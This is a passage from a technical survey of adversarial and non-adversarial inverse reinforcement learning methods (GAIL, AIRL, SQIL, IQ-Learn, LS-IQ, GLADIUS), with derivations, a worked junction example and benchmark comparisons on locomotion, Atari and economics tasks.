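| None | Zero if the occupancy measures are equal, infinite otherwise | Exact matching |
| Zero for rewards w·φ with the length of w at most 1, infinite for all others | Length of the gap between the feature totals | Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, plus entropy |
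| Ho and Ermon's ψ_GA | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant | GAIL |

Exact matching is impractical with a finite dataset. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never occur in the demonstrations, and the learner would have to avoid all of them merely because the dataset is too small to include them. Restricting the reward to a few features solves that problem but may hide important differences. For example, if the only feature records stopping, the reward can't distinguish left from right at the junction.

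Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any reward that is positive everywhere. It equals the average of r − log(1 − exp(−r)) over the expert's state-action pairs, so it is severe when the expert's actions earn almost nothing. Putting it into the definition of ψ* leaves

max over r of Σ [ ρ_E log(1 − exp(−r)) − ρ_π r ].

Now write D for 1 − exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the expression becomes

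max over D of Σ [ ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) ].

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier, where D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. (The original paper defines D as the probability that it came from the learner.) The best classifier is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). If the occupancy measures are scaled to sum to one, its log-likelihood is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them minus a constant. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as the sum of the KL divergences of ρ_E and ρ_π from their average.

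Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same objective. They learn to produce realistic images by training a generator against a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the generator.

### Training and results

Each round of GAIL has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
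2. Take a gradient step that improves the discriminator at separating these records from the demonstrations.
3. Take one step of reinforcement learning with −log(1 − D) as the reward.

For the last step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update. The algorithm needs no model of the dynamics.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tests GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. The experts were policies trained on each task's true cost, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60%. Cloning did better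 on Reacher, an arm-reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

GAIL reduces only the number of demonstrations needed. It required about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true cost. The entropy term also mattered little in these experiments, since Ho and Ermon set its weight to zero on every task except Reacher, where they also tried 0.001. In practice, GAIL was therefore mostly a method for matching occupancy measures.

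### What the discriminator contains after training

The junction example shows why the reward GAIL uses to train its policy can't be reused elsewhere. The table compares the coin-tossing learner with one that already behaves like the soft-optimal expert.

| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Coin-tosser's occupancy | D | GAIL reward | GAIL reward at a perfect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
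| A, stop | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.511 | 0.693 |
| A, go | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.847 | 0.693 |
| B, left | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.847 | 0.693 |
| B, right | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.847 | 0.693 |

While the learner differs from the expert, the reward reflects that difference, so it depends on both. Rawat and Rust add that it also depends on the training environment, because the dynamics affect both occupancy measures. Once the occupancy measures match, D is 1/2 everywhere and the reward is the same for every action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

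In an endless discounted task, a constant reward would make all policies equally good. At the junction, it favors going, which takes two steps and so collects the reward of 0.693 twice. A new soft agent with α = 1, trained on the finished discriminator, would go in 80% of its runs, compared with the expert's 67%.

A positive entropy weight changes this a little. The policy stops short of matching the expert perfectly, and the discriminator keeps just enough signal to offset the entropy term's pull towards randomness. With a weight of 0.001 or zero, there is almost no signal to recover.

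### AIRL: building the policy into the discriminator

GAIL's discriminator has to learn the ratio between the expert's behaviour and the learner's, although the learner's own action probabilities are known. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed inserting them directly. For a whole path ζ, their discriminator is

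D(ζ) = p(ζ) / (p(ζ) + q(ζ)), where p(ζ) = exp(−c(ζ))/Z,

q is the learner's known distribution over paths, and only the cost c and the constant Z are trained. The best p is the expert's distribution, whatever q happens to be. So the cost keeps its meaning after the learner has caught up. They also proved that training this discriminator amounts to guided cost learning. The best Z is the importance-sampling estimate of the previous section, and the gradient for c is the maximum-entropy one.

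Whole paths turned out to be a poor unit for a classifier. When Fu and colleagues implemented the idea, it failed on every benchmark except a simple pendulum, because the discriminator overfitted. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single transitions:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

The policy trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D). The denominators of D and 1 − D cancel, which leaves f − log π(a|s). The average of −log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus with α = 1.

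When the agent matches the expert perfectly, D is again 1/2 everywhere, but this now implies exp(f) = π_E(a|s), so f = log π_E(a|s). For a soft-optimal expert, this is the soft advantage, Q − V. At the junction, a soft agent trained on this f goes two times in three, as the expert does.

Using single transitions instead of whole paths makes the fitted f depend on the learner during training, which would not happen with an ideal discriminator over whole paths. Until the learner's state-action distribution matches the expert's, the best f is log π_E(a|s) plus the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's state-visitation frequency to the learner's.

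An advantage mixes what an action earns now with what it makes possible later. To separate them, Fu and colleagues gave f a fixed structure:

f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is meant to be the reward. The remaining terms have the form of potential shaping, and h is meant to absorb the value of each state. This structure matches the soft advantage under deterministic dynamics, r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s), which suggests g = r and h = V.

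Nothing in the classifier's loss enforces that split, however. All of the following pairs of g and h give the same f at the junction, with h = 0 at the end of the episode:

| | g for stop | g for go | g for left and right | h(A) | h(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and soft values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.099 | 1.693 |
| Everything in g | −1.099 | −0.405 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.693 |

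Fu and colleagues narrow the choice by making g depend only on the state, and they prove that under further conditions g then equals the true reward up to a constant. (A later section covers this theorem and its tests.) At the junction, the true reward depends on the action, so the restriction excludes it but still allows a reward of zero everywhere.

AIRL imitated the expert about as well as GAIL did in Fu and colleagues' tests with 50 demonstrations. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, AIRL scored 1,239, GAIL 1,359 and the expert 1,538. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643. Making AIRL's reward depend only on the state cut its Half-Cheetah score to 892, so a reward designed to work in other environments may be less useful for copying the expert in the original one.

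### Why the game is hard to train

The policy in an adversarial method learns from a reward that changes every round, and the discriminator learns from a policy that is also changing. Barde, Roy and colleagues describe this in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* as unstable adversarial training compounded by brittle reinforcement learning.

The formula that turns D into a reward also affects training. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that AIRL's formula rewards state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner and equally penalises those the expert visits less often, while GAIL's only encourages actions that the learner takes too rarely. The coin-tosser at the junction, for example, stops too often. The log-odds of the best free classifier would give it −0.405 for stopping, whereas GAIL's formula gives it +0.511, so it learns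 to stop less only because the reward for going is higher.

Barde and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning step. Their discriminator compares the probability of a path under the previous policy with its probability under a new, trainable one. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, so only action probabilities remain. After training, the new policy is the best available estimate of the expert and collects the next batch of data. They report that the method matches or outperforms common imitation methods, but it still depends on a classifier trained against changing data.

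### Maximising the likelihood directly

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, dispense with the classifier. They look for the reward r_θ, which may be a neural network, whose soft-optimal policy π_θ makes the expert's actions most likely:

max over θ of E_E[ Σ γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

As with linear rewards, this likelihood equals the expert's expected reward minus the average of V_θ(s_0). V_θ(s_0) is a maximum over policies, so maximising the likelihood is equivalent to solving the original game with no penalty on the reward. The usual label "non-adversarial" describes the training procedure more than the objective. The reward changes slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the best response to it. Each iteration evaluates the soft Q-function, sets the new policy proportional to exp(Q), samples one path from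 the expert and one from the learner, and takes a small step in θ.

Zeng and colleagues proved that this single loop converges. With a step size proportional to 1/√K over K iterations, both the average squared gradient and the average gap between log π and the log of the best-response policy fall at the rate 1/√K. The procedure finds the best weights if the reward is linear in its features, but with a neural network it only approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best one. The proof assumes exact soft Q-values, whereas in practice Zeng and colleagues use a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for training entropy-regularised policies with neural networks.

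They tested the method on five simulated walking and running tasks, using a single expert path. The version whose reward depends on state and action reached 80% to 98% of the expert's score, compared with 19% to 78% for GAIL. They left AIRL out of this comparison because it performed poorly even after considerable tuning. The method's lead was much smaller over f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching the states that the expert visits, and f-IRL did better than this version on Half-Cheetah.

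### Trust-region reward optimisation

A small step along the gradient usually raises the likelihood, but Zeng and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that every step will. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) seek that guarantee in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*. They evaluate a proposed reward with the old policy, which avoids training a new one. The estimate is too optimistic because another policy may do better under the new reward. They prove that the error is at most Cε, where ε is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair and C is a constant. If each update maximises the estimate minus Cε, and the policy is solved exactly each time, the likelihood never falls.

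This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the best update is to leave the reward unchanged, in which case the likelihood neither falls nor rises. An update improves the estimate by the sum of (ρ_E − ρ_π) times the change in reward. Each occupancy measure sums to 1/(1 − γ), so the improvement is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The penalty is larger than this, because its constant C exceeds 2|A|/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. TRPO, the model for this approach, avoids the problem because its penalty shrinks with the square of the step size.

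Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often so large that the updates are too small. Their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable weight, which rises when the reward has changed by more than a target amount and falls when it has changed by much less. PIRO also measures the change in reward on sampled pairs and trains the policy only approximately, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

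Those experiments use the same five kinds of locomotion task, again with a single expert path. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the expert's. The 2022 columns show Zeng and colleagues' results, and the 2025 columns show Chen and colleagues'.

| Task | GAIL, 2022 | GAIL, 2025 | f-IRL, 2022 | f-IRL, 2025 | Maximum likelihood, 2022 | Maximum likelihood, 2025 | PIRO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
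| Hopper | 78 | 97 | 86 | 10 | 87 | 91 | 93 |
| Half-Cheetah | 65 | 11 | 86 | 0 | 80 | 97 | 103 |
| Walker | 21 | 75 | 84 | 4 | 84 | 87 | 102 |
| Ant | 19 | 17 | 77 | 17 | 84 | 91 | 101 |
| Humanoid | 56 | 9 | 98 | 9 | 98 | 101 | 108 |

PIRO has the highest score on every task except Hopper, where GAIL scores higher. Its lead over maximum-likelihood IRL is modest, and a learner that scores 108% collected more reward than the expert but did not necessarily imitate it more closely. The results for GAIL and f-IRL differ so much between the two papers that neither set of baselines can be trusted without further checks. AIRL reached at most 18% of the expert's score in the 2025 tests, although Fu and colleagues had found it as good as GAIL.

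The gap was wider on four robotics tasks. In the smallest of three mazes for a simulated ant, PIRO scored 25.7 against the expert's 35.6, and the best of the other methods scored 11.9. On a task in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, PIRO scored well above the other methods but reached only 254 against the expert's 1,063, even with ten demonstrations. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL, and it needs new interaction with the environment throughout training.

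## Learning a soft Q-function from demonstrations: SQIL and IQ-Learn

PIRO, like GAIL and AIRL before it, trains a reward and a policy side by side. A single soft Q-function can replace both. Its softmax is a policy, and solving the soft Bellman equation for the reward gives (with α = 1)

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')], where V(s') = log Σ exp Q(s',a').

Fitting Q to the demonstrations therefore gives both a policy and a reward. SQIL learns Q from rewards fixed in advance, while IQ-Learn fits Q directly without fixing the rewards first.

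### SQIL: reward 1 for the expert, 0 for the learner

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, start from soft Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that stores past transitions in a buffer and repeatedly moves Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s'). The algorithm can learn from transitions that another policy produced, so the expert's demonstrations can go into the buffer as well. Three changes turn it into an imitation method:

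1. Put the demonstrations in the buffer and label every transition with a reward of 1.
2. Run the current policy and add its transitions with a reward of 0, whatever it did.
3. Draw half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own transitions.

The loss is

δ²(demonstrations, 1) + λ δ²(learner's transitions, 0),

where δ²(D, r) is the squared soft Bellman error, the average of (Q(s,a) − r − γV(s'))² over the transitions in D. There is no reward network and no classifier. The learner still finds its way back to the expert's path after a mistake, because Q-learning passes the value of the demonstrated states back to any state from which the learner can reach them.

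Suppose the only demonstration at the junction is "go, left", and ignore for the moment that the learner will sometimes take the same actions. Then Q(B,left) = 1 and Q(B,right) = 0, so V(B) = log(e + 1) = 1.313 and the learner turns left with probability 0.73. At A, Q(A,go) = 1 + 1.313 = 2.313 and Q(A,stop) = 0, so it goes with probability 0.91. The probability of the demonstrated action is higher at A because going earns a reward and leads to B, where the learner can earn another.

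Once the learner copies the expert, the same transition sits in the buffer with both labels. The Q-function that minimises the loss then implies a compromise reward of

p_E / (p_E + λ p_π),

where p_E is the transition's share of the demonstrations and p_π its share of the learner's data. With λ = 1 this is the output D of GAIL's best classifier. It starts near 1 and falls as the learner improves. Reddy and colleagues point out that balanced batches keep it from dropping below 1/(1 + λ), whereas without them the growing pile of zero-reward copies would push it towards zero. They recommend stopping once the loss has converged. At the junction with λ = 1, and with only the current policy's transitions in the learner's half, the rewards settle at 0.52 for going and 0.63 for turning left. The corresponding probabilities are 0.83 and 0.65, so the learner ends up less faithful to its one demonstration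 than the first calculation suggested.

Reddy and colleagues left open whether SQIL would match the expert's occupancy measure with unlimited demonstrations. It would not do so at the junction. If the learner matched the soft-optimal expert exactly, every action would have an effective reward of 1/2. This constant reward favours going, as does the one from GAIL's finished discriminator. A soft agent would go in 77% of its runs instead of the expert's 67%, so the match would not last.

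### Behavioural cloning with a penalty on implied rewards

Reddy and colleagues derive something close to SQIL's constant rewards from behavioural cloning. They write the clone's policy as the softmax of a Q-function, so the cloning loss for one demonstrated step is −(Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)). Like any cloning loss, it leaves Q arbitrary in states that the expert never visited. To address this, Piot, Geist and Pietquin had earlier added a penalty on the absolute values of the rewards that Q implies, which favours sparse rewards (most of them exactly zero). Reddy and colleagues square the rewards instead, for smoothness, and apply the penalty to both the demonstrations and the learner's own transitions.

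Let r_t = Q(s_t,a_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) be the implied reward at step t. With γ = 1, the cloning loss for that step becomes

V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) − r_t.

The V terms cancel along the path, except for the first, because the value at the end of the episode is zero. Adding the penalty λr_t² at each step gives a total for the demonstration of

V(s_0) + Σ (λr_t² − r_t).

Completing the square turns each term in the sum into λ(r_t − 1/(2λ))² minus a constant. With λ = 1/2, minimising the sum pulls the implied reward on the demonstrations towards 1. The learner's own transitions contribute only the penalty, which pulls their implied rewards towards 0. The resulting loss is SQIL's loss plus V(s_0).

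However, SQIL leaves out the leftover term, V(s_0), which is the reward and entropy that a soft agent expects from the initial state. Penalising this term holds down the value of everything the learner might do, but the version that included it did worse in Reddy and colleagues' tests. The derivation therefore explains where the constant rewards come from better than it explains why SQIL works.

### The rotated car

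The main test uses a racing game in which the learner sees only images. The 20 demonstrations start with the car parallel to the track. In the harder condition, the car starts at a right angle to the track, a position that never occurs in the demonstrations, so the learner has to make a tight turn before it can copy them.

| | Car rotated by 90 degrees | Car starts as in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
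| Random policy | −21 | −68 |
| Behavioural cloning | −45 | 698 |
| GAIL with deep Q-learning | −97 | −66 |
| SQIL | 375 | 704 |
| Expert | 480 | 704 |

The cloned policy tends to drive straight ahead into the grass, while SQIL learns to turn back onto the road. SQIL had the advantage of training from the rotated position, whereas cloning involves no interaction with the environment. GAIL also trained in the environment, but it did no better than a random policy even from the normal start. The table therefore shows that GAIL's image classifier failed to train, but little about how constant rewards compare with learned ones.

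A second experiment shows which parts of SQIL matter. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, Reddy and colleagues moved the starting position to one that the demonstrations never visit. SQIL landed successfully in 89% of episodes and the clone in 7%. Removing the learner's own transitions (λ = 0) cut SQIL's success rate to 12%. Setting γ = 0, which removes the dynamics, cut it to 41%, and using a random policy to collect the extra transitions cut it to 47%. The penalised clone, with its V(s_0) term, reached 66%.

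The reward barely decays in either test. Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the car and to one millionth for the lander, so the effective reward for a demonstrated transition could not drop much below 1. Such a small weight still has an effect, because a transition that appears only in the learner's data has a reward of zero however small the weight is.

### IQ-Learn: from a game to a single function

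SQIL picks its rewards by hand. Garg and colleagues instead return to the game behind GAIL, written here with the signs reversed:

max over r, min over π of Σ ρ_E r − Σ ρ_π r − H(π) − ψ(r).

Their first step replaces the reward by a Q-function. For any policy π, define V^π(s) as the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions. The inverse soft Bellman operator then turns Q into a reward:

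r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')].

For a fixed policy and γ below 1, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one solution Q for each reward, so searching over Q-functions is equivalent to searching over rewards.

The second step simplifies the learner's side. Its expected reward plus its entropy is by definition its soft value at the start, so

Σ ρ_π r + H(π) = E[V^π(s_0)].

The learner's occupancy measure has now disappeared. (With Garg and colleagues' scaling, the right-hand side has a factor of 1 − γ.)

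Third, they restrict the penalty to an average over the expert's state-action pairs. Writing g for the penalty on a single reward and φ(r) = r − g(r), the game becomes

max over Q, min over π of Σ ρ_E φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s')]) − E[V^π(s_0)].

The last step solves for the policy. As the derivation of the soft-optimal policy showed, the softmax of Q makes V^π as large as possible in every state at once. If φ is increasing, a larger V^π lowers both terms, which is what the learner wants. So the softmax is the best reply to any Q, V^π becomes the soft value V, and only one function remains:

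J(Q) = Σ ρ_E φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]) − E[V(s_0)].

V is a convex function of Q, which makes the implied reward concave in Q. Applying an increasing concave φ and subtracting V(s_0) both preserve concavity. J is therefore concave in Q, so any local maximum is global, and maximizing J solves the original game without an adversary. This holds when Q is a table of values, but if a neural network represents Q, J need not be concave in the network's weights.

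### Choosing the penalty

As with GAIL, the penalty determines which distance between the two occupancy measures the learner minimises. Garg and colleagues single out three:

| Restriction on the reward | Penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between −R and R | Zero inside the range, infinite outside | Total variation, times 2R |
| Changes by at most K per unit of distance between state-action pairs | Zero if it holds, infinite otherwise | Wasserstein-1, times K |
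| Small squares | c r², averaged over the expert's pairs | Chi-squared, divided by 4c |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Wasserstein-1 is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The chi-squared divergence is Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)²/ρ_E, so a given difference counts for more where the expert rarely goes. Garg and colleagues used the chi-squared divergence for their main results because Wasserstein-1 was harder to stabilise on complex tasks.

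With the chi-squared penalty, the loss to minimise is

−Σ ρ_E [r_Q − c r_Q²] + E[V(s_0)], where r_Q = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')].

In practice, fitting V only at starting states leads to overfitting, so Garg and colleagues average V(s) − γV(s') over a mixture of expert and learner transitions. This gives the same quantity, as would averaging over the visits of any policy. With continuous actions, the sum inside V is impractical to compute, so a separate policy network approximates the softmax, and the algorithm alternates between improving Q and moving the policy towards the softmax of Q.

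If the learner has no access to the environment, only expert transitions are available for that average. The V(s') terms then cancel, and the loss becomes

−Σ ρ_E log π_Q(a|s) + c Σ ρ_E r_Q²,

where π_Q is the softmax of Q. The first term is behavioural cloning. Offline IQ-Learn is thus a clone with a penalty on its implied rewards, much like the one that Reddy and colleagues derived, but without the learner's transitions. The dynamics enter only through the penalty.

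At the junction, IQ-Learn reproduces the soft-optimal expert perfectly with a reward of zero for every action. As the AIRL example showed, the true reward explains this expert no better. The penalty favors the smaller of the two rewards, but size is not evidence of what the expert wanted.

### Scores and recovered rewards

Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on simulated locomotion with one demonstration per task. ValueDICE, in the third column, also learns a Q-function but trains its policy adversarially.

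| Task | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,080 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn comes close to the expert on every task. GAIL's score on Humanoid is surprising because Ho and Ermon had found that GAIL matched their expert on that task. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn scored 19 on Pong (expert 21), 320 on Breakout (expert 376) and 3,025 on BeamRider (expert 4,295). Its normalised scores were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL. These results are from 2021 and compare IQ-Learn only with methods available then.

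The paper also reports how well the recovered rewards correlate with the true ones: 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 on Lunar Lander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, GAIL's rewards reached 0.90 and SQIL's 0.72. These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The Hopper correlation is between total rewards over whole episodes, which can agree even if the rewards for individual actions do not. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step until the pole falls, so its true reward does not vary from step to step. The correlation there can only be between episode totals, which measure how long the pole stayed up, and any reward that is positive on average would track that.

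In a more direct comparison on a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of classical maximum-entropy IRL and ran more than three times as fast. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that IQ-Learn's rewards depend on the dynamics of the environment, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments. Zeng and colleagues go further and count IQ-Learn and SQIL among methods that give up some accuracy in the reward to find the policy more efficiently.

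### How different are the two methods?

Garg and colleagues object that SQIL's reward is not a function of the state and action. The same transition earns 1 if it comes from the demonstrations and 0 if it comes from the learner, so the target keeps changing with the sampling. They argue that SQIL therefore has no unique point of convergence and can become unstable near the end of training. Averaged over many batches, a transition's reward does have a definite value, the compromise reward above, but that value changes with the policy. Reddy and colleagues partly concede the point by advising that training be stopped early.

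IQ-Learn has a stability problem of its own. With the chi-squared penalty, the best reward against a given learner is

r = (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) / (2c).

It cannot exceed 1/(2c), but it has no lower limit. In the junction example with the single demonstration "go, left", the penalty covers only those two actions, so the loss keeps falling as Q(A,stop) and Q(B,right) decrease towards minus infinity. For their locomotion tasks, Garg and colleagues avoided this by also penalising rewards on the learner's transitions, a change their theory does not cover.

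Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what that change does. With equal weight on both sources and an overall strength of c, the best reward becomes

r = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. If the learner visits a pair 100 times as often as the expert, the original formula gives −49.5/c and the new one −0.98/c. The learner now minimises the chi-squared divergence between the expert and an even mixture of expert and learner, which is bounded too.

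On expert data the objective contains r − (c/2)r², which is largest at r = 1/c, and on learner data it contains −r − (c/2)r², which is largest at r = −1/c. Completing the square again shows that, up to an entropy term that does not affect the update of Q, the version of IQ-Learn run on these tasks minimizes a squared Bellman error with fixed rewards, as SQIL does. With c = 1 the rewards are 1 on expert data and −1 on learner data, while SQIL uses 1 and 0.

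With a label of −1 for the learner, the two labels average to zero instead of 1/2 when learner and expert match, so longer episodes earn no bonus. At the junction, a soft agent with zero reward goes two times in three, as the expert does, so the match is stable, which it was not under SQIL.

Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that once the penalty depends on the learner's visits, the softmax of Q is no longer the learner's best policy, because the learner can change the penalty by going elsewhere. They corrected this inconsistency with an extra network that predicts future squared rewards, but it made little difference in their experiments. A cruder change, replacing the moving target for demonstrated actions with the constant r_max/(1 − γ), helped far more. This constant is the value of earning the expert's reward forever, and they acknowledge that only intuition justifies using it. The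 fixed target also pulls the Q-values of all demonstrated actions towards the same number, which removes much of what could be learned from Q about the expert's preferences.

### When an episode ends

Both SQIL and IQ-Learn give a finished episode a value of zero. An agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode if the rewards during it are positive, and by ending it quickly if they are negative.

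This bias can inflate a method's results. In the shifted Lunar Lander test, a version of GAIL with only negative rewards succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 89% for SQIL, because landing ends the episode and the negative rewards gave the agent an incentive to end it. A corrected version of GAIL reached 67%. Reddy and colleagues report that SQIL did well both in tasks where ending the episode is a failure and in tasks where it is the goal, and they conclude that SQIL is not sensitive to this difference.

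Al-Hafez and colleagues found that how IQ-Learn handles the end of an episode can matter. They built a task in which a point has to reach a green area in the middle, and entering a red area ends the episode. The expert never touches the red area. IQ-Learn did not reach the goal consistently because it was penalized too little for ending the episode. Their method, LS-IQ, treats the end as a state that lasts forever and gives the same reward at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a learner's reward of −1, running into the red area is worth −100 instead of 0, and the agent solved the task. The same rule gives +100 when the expert ends an episode, so the method does not have to know in advance whether ending is good.

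On six locomotion tasks, with between 1 and 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. One variant of IQ-Learn did poorly on Walker, Hopper and a new humanoid robot called Atlas, all tasks in which a fall can end the episode early. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect the same bias caused these results but did not isolate it. *RIZE* (2025), a method with an adaptive penalty, still uses the underlying operator and builds on IQ-Learn's implicit reward.

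### What fixes the level of Q

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) raise a more basic objection to the recovered reward in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. They argue that a Q-function learned by matching occupancy may violate the Bellman equation, which would make it invalid to compute a reward from it. IQ-Learn defines its reward by that equation, so any Q satisfies it for some reward, but the objection makes sense if the equation has to hold for the expert's actual reward. Q can then be wrong in two ways.

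The first concerns states that the expert visited, where action frequencies do not determine the level of Q. IQ-Learn's penalty sets the level by keeping rewards small, which is why its result at the junction was zero everywhere.

The second concerns states outside the data. Suppose the expert always stops at A. The offline loss then contains no Q-value from B, so V(B) is whatever the network happens to produce. This makes the implied reward for going, Q(A,go) − V(B), arbitrary too. The policy at B is also arbitrary, just as it would be with behavioral cloning.

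Kang and colleagues address the first problem with an assumption from econometrics. In every state there must be one "anchor" action whose reward the observer already knows. Their method, GLADIUS, minimises

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a is the anchor] (r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] − Q(s,a))²,

averaged over the expert's data. The first term is behavioural cloning, as in offline IQ-Learn. The second also acts on an implied reward, but where IQ-Learn pulls all of them towards zero, GLADIUS pulls one per state towards its known value.

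In the junction example, suppose the observer knows that stopping and turning left each have reward 1. Then Q(B,left) = 1, and since the expert turns right equally often, Q(B,right) = 1 and V(B) = 1.693. At A, Q(A,stop) = 1, and the expert goes twice as often as it stops, so Q(A,go) = 1 + log 2 = 1.693. The reward for going is therefore 1.693 − 1.693 = 0, and the observer has recovered every true reward. If the anchors were wrongly set to 0, the same steps would give a reward of zero for every action, so the correct anchors supply information that the behaviour does not contain.

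The data usually contain only one next state for each visit. When transitions are random, squaring the error on that single sample adds γ² times the variance of V(s'), and more data does not remove this excess. GLADIUS trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s') and subtracts γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))² to cancel the excess. The final reward is Q − γζ. SQIL and IQ-Learn also square single-sample errors but do not correct for this. Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS's alternating updates converge to the best solution under conditions that sufficiently wide neural networks meet with high probability.

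Their main test is a standard problem from economics, in which a manager decides each period whether to maintain a bus engine or replace it. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, replacement costs 5, and mileage increases randomly. The table shows the average percentage error in the recovered reward, weighted by how often the expert encountered each situation.

| Demonstrated buses (100 periods each) | GLADIUS | Classical method, given the dynamics and the form of the reward | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn |
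|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4% | 3.6% | 81% | 114% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 72% | 113% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 46% | 119% |

IQ-Learn's error was larger than the 100% that a reward of zero everywhere would give, and more data did not help. The comparison favors GLADIUS, though, because GLADIUS is given one of the two rewards in every state, apparently the replacement cost, which it reproduces almost perfectly. IQ-Learn's loss cannot use this information. The experiment therefore confirms that demonstrations alone do not determine the level of the reward, but it does not show how well IQ-Learn would do if its output were shifted to match the same known rewards.

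GLADIUS does not solve the second problem. Kang and colleagues define their target only on states that the expert reaches, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) likewise limits the recovered rewards to state-action pairs that the data support. With 50 buses, the expert never continued at a mileage of 10, and GLADIUS estimated the reward for continuing there at −13.7, against a true value of −10. The classical method, which assumes that costs rise linearly, came closer, at −9.7.

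Kang and colleagues also compared how well the methods imitate the expert without access to the environment. The table shows each method's score on Lunar Lander as a percentage of the expert's, using results from the June 2026 version of the paper.

| Demonstrations | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 84 | 103 |
| 3 | 107 | 102 | 104 |
| 7 | 101 | 105 | 106 |
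| 15 | 106 | 107 | 107 |

All three matched the expert on CartPole and were nearly level on Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed arm. The paper's conclusion that cloning consistently beats GLADIUS at imitation is overstated, since GLADIUS led on Lunar Lander with one and three demonstrations. More strikingly, IQ-Learn had no advantage over plain cloning. Garg and colleagues had found a large advantage on the same three tasks, but they used different experts and gave the learners only every fifth or twentieth step of each demonstration. When the demonstrations are complete and the tasks are easy, a penalty on implied rewards has little left to improve.

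## Reading a reward from a cloned policy: coherent soft imitation learning

If plain cloning does as well as IQ-Learn on easy tasks, a cloned policy looks like a good starting point for harder ones. But GAIL, IQ-Learn and similar methods start with an untrained reward or Q-function, so further training can make a good policy worse. When Watson and colleagues started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, the policy quickly lost what it had learned from cloning. Their own method, coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), derives the reward from the cloned policy. They call this reward "coherent" because the cloned policy is optimal for it.

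### The log-policy reward

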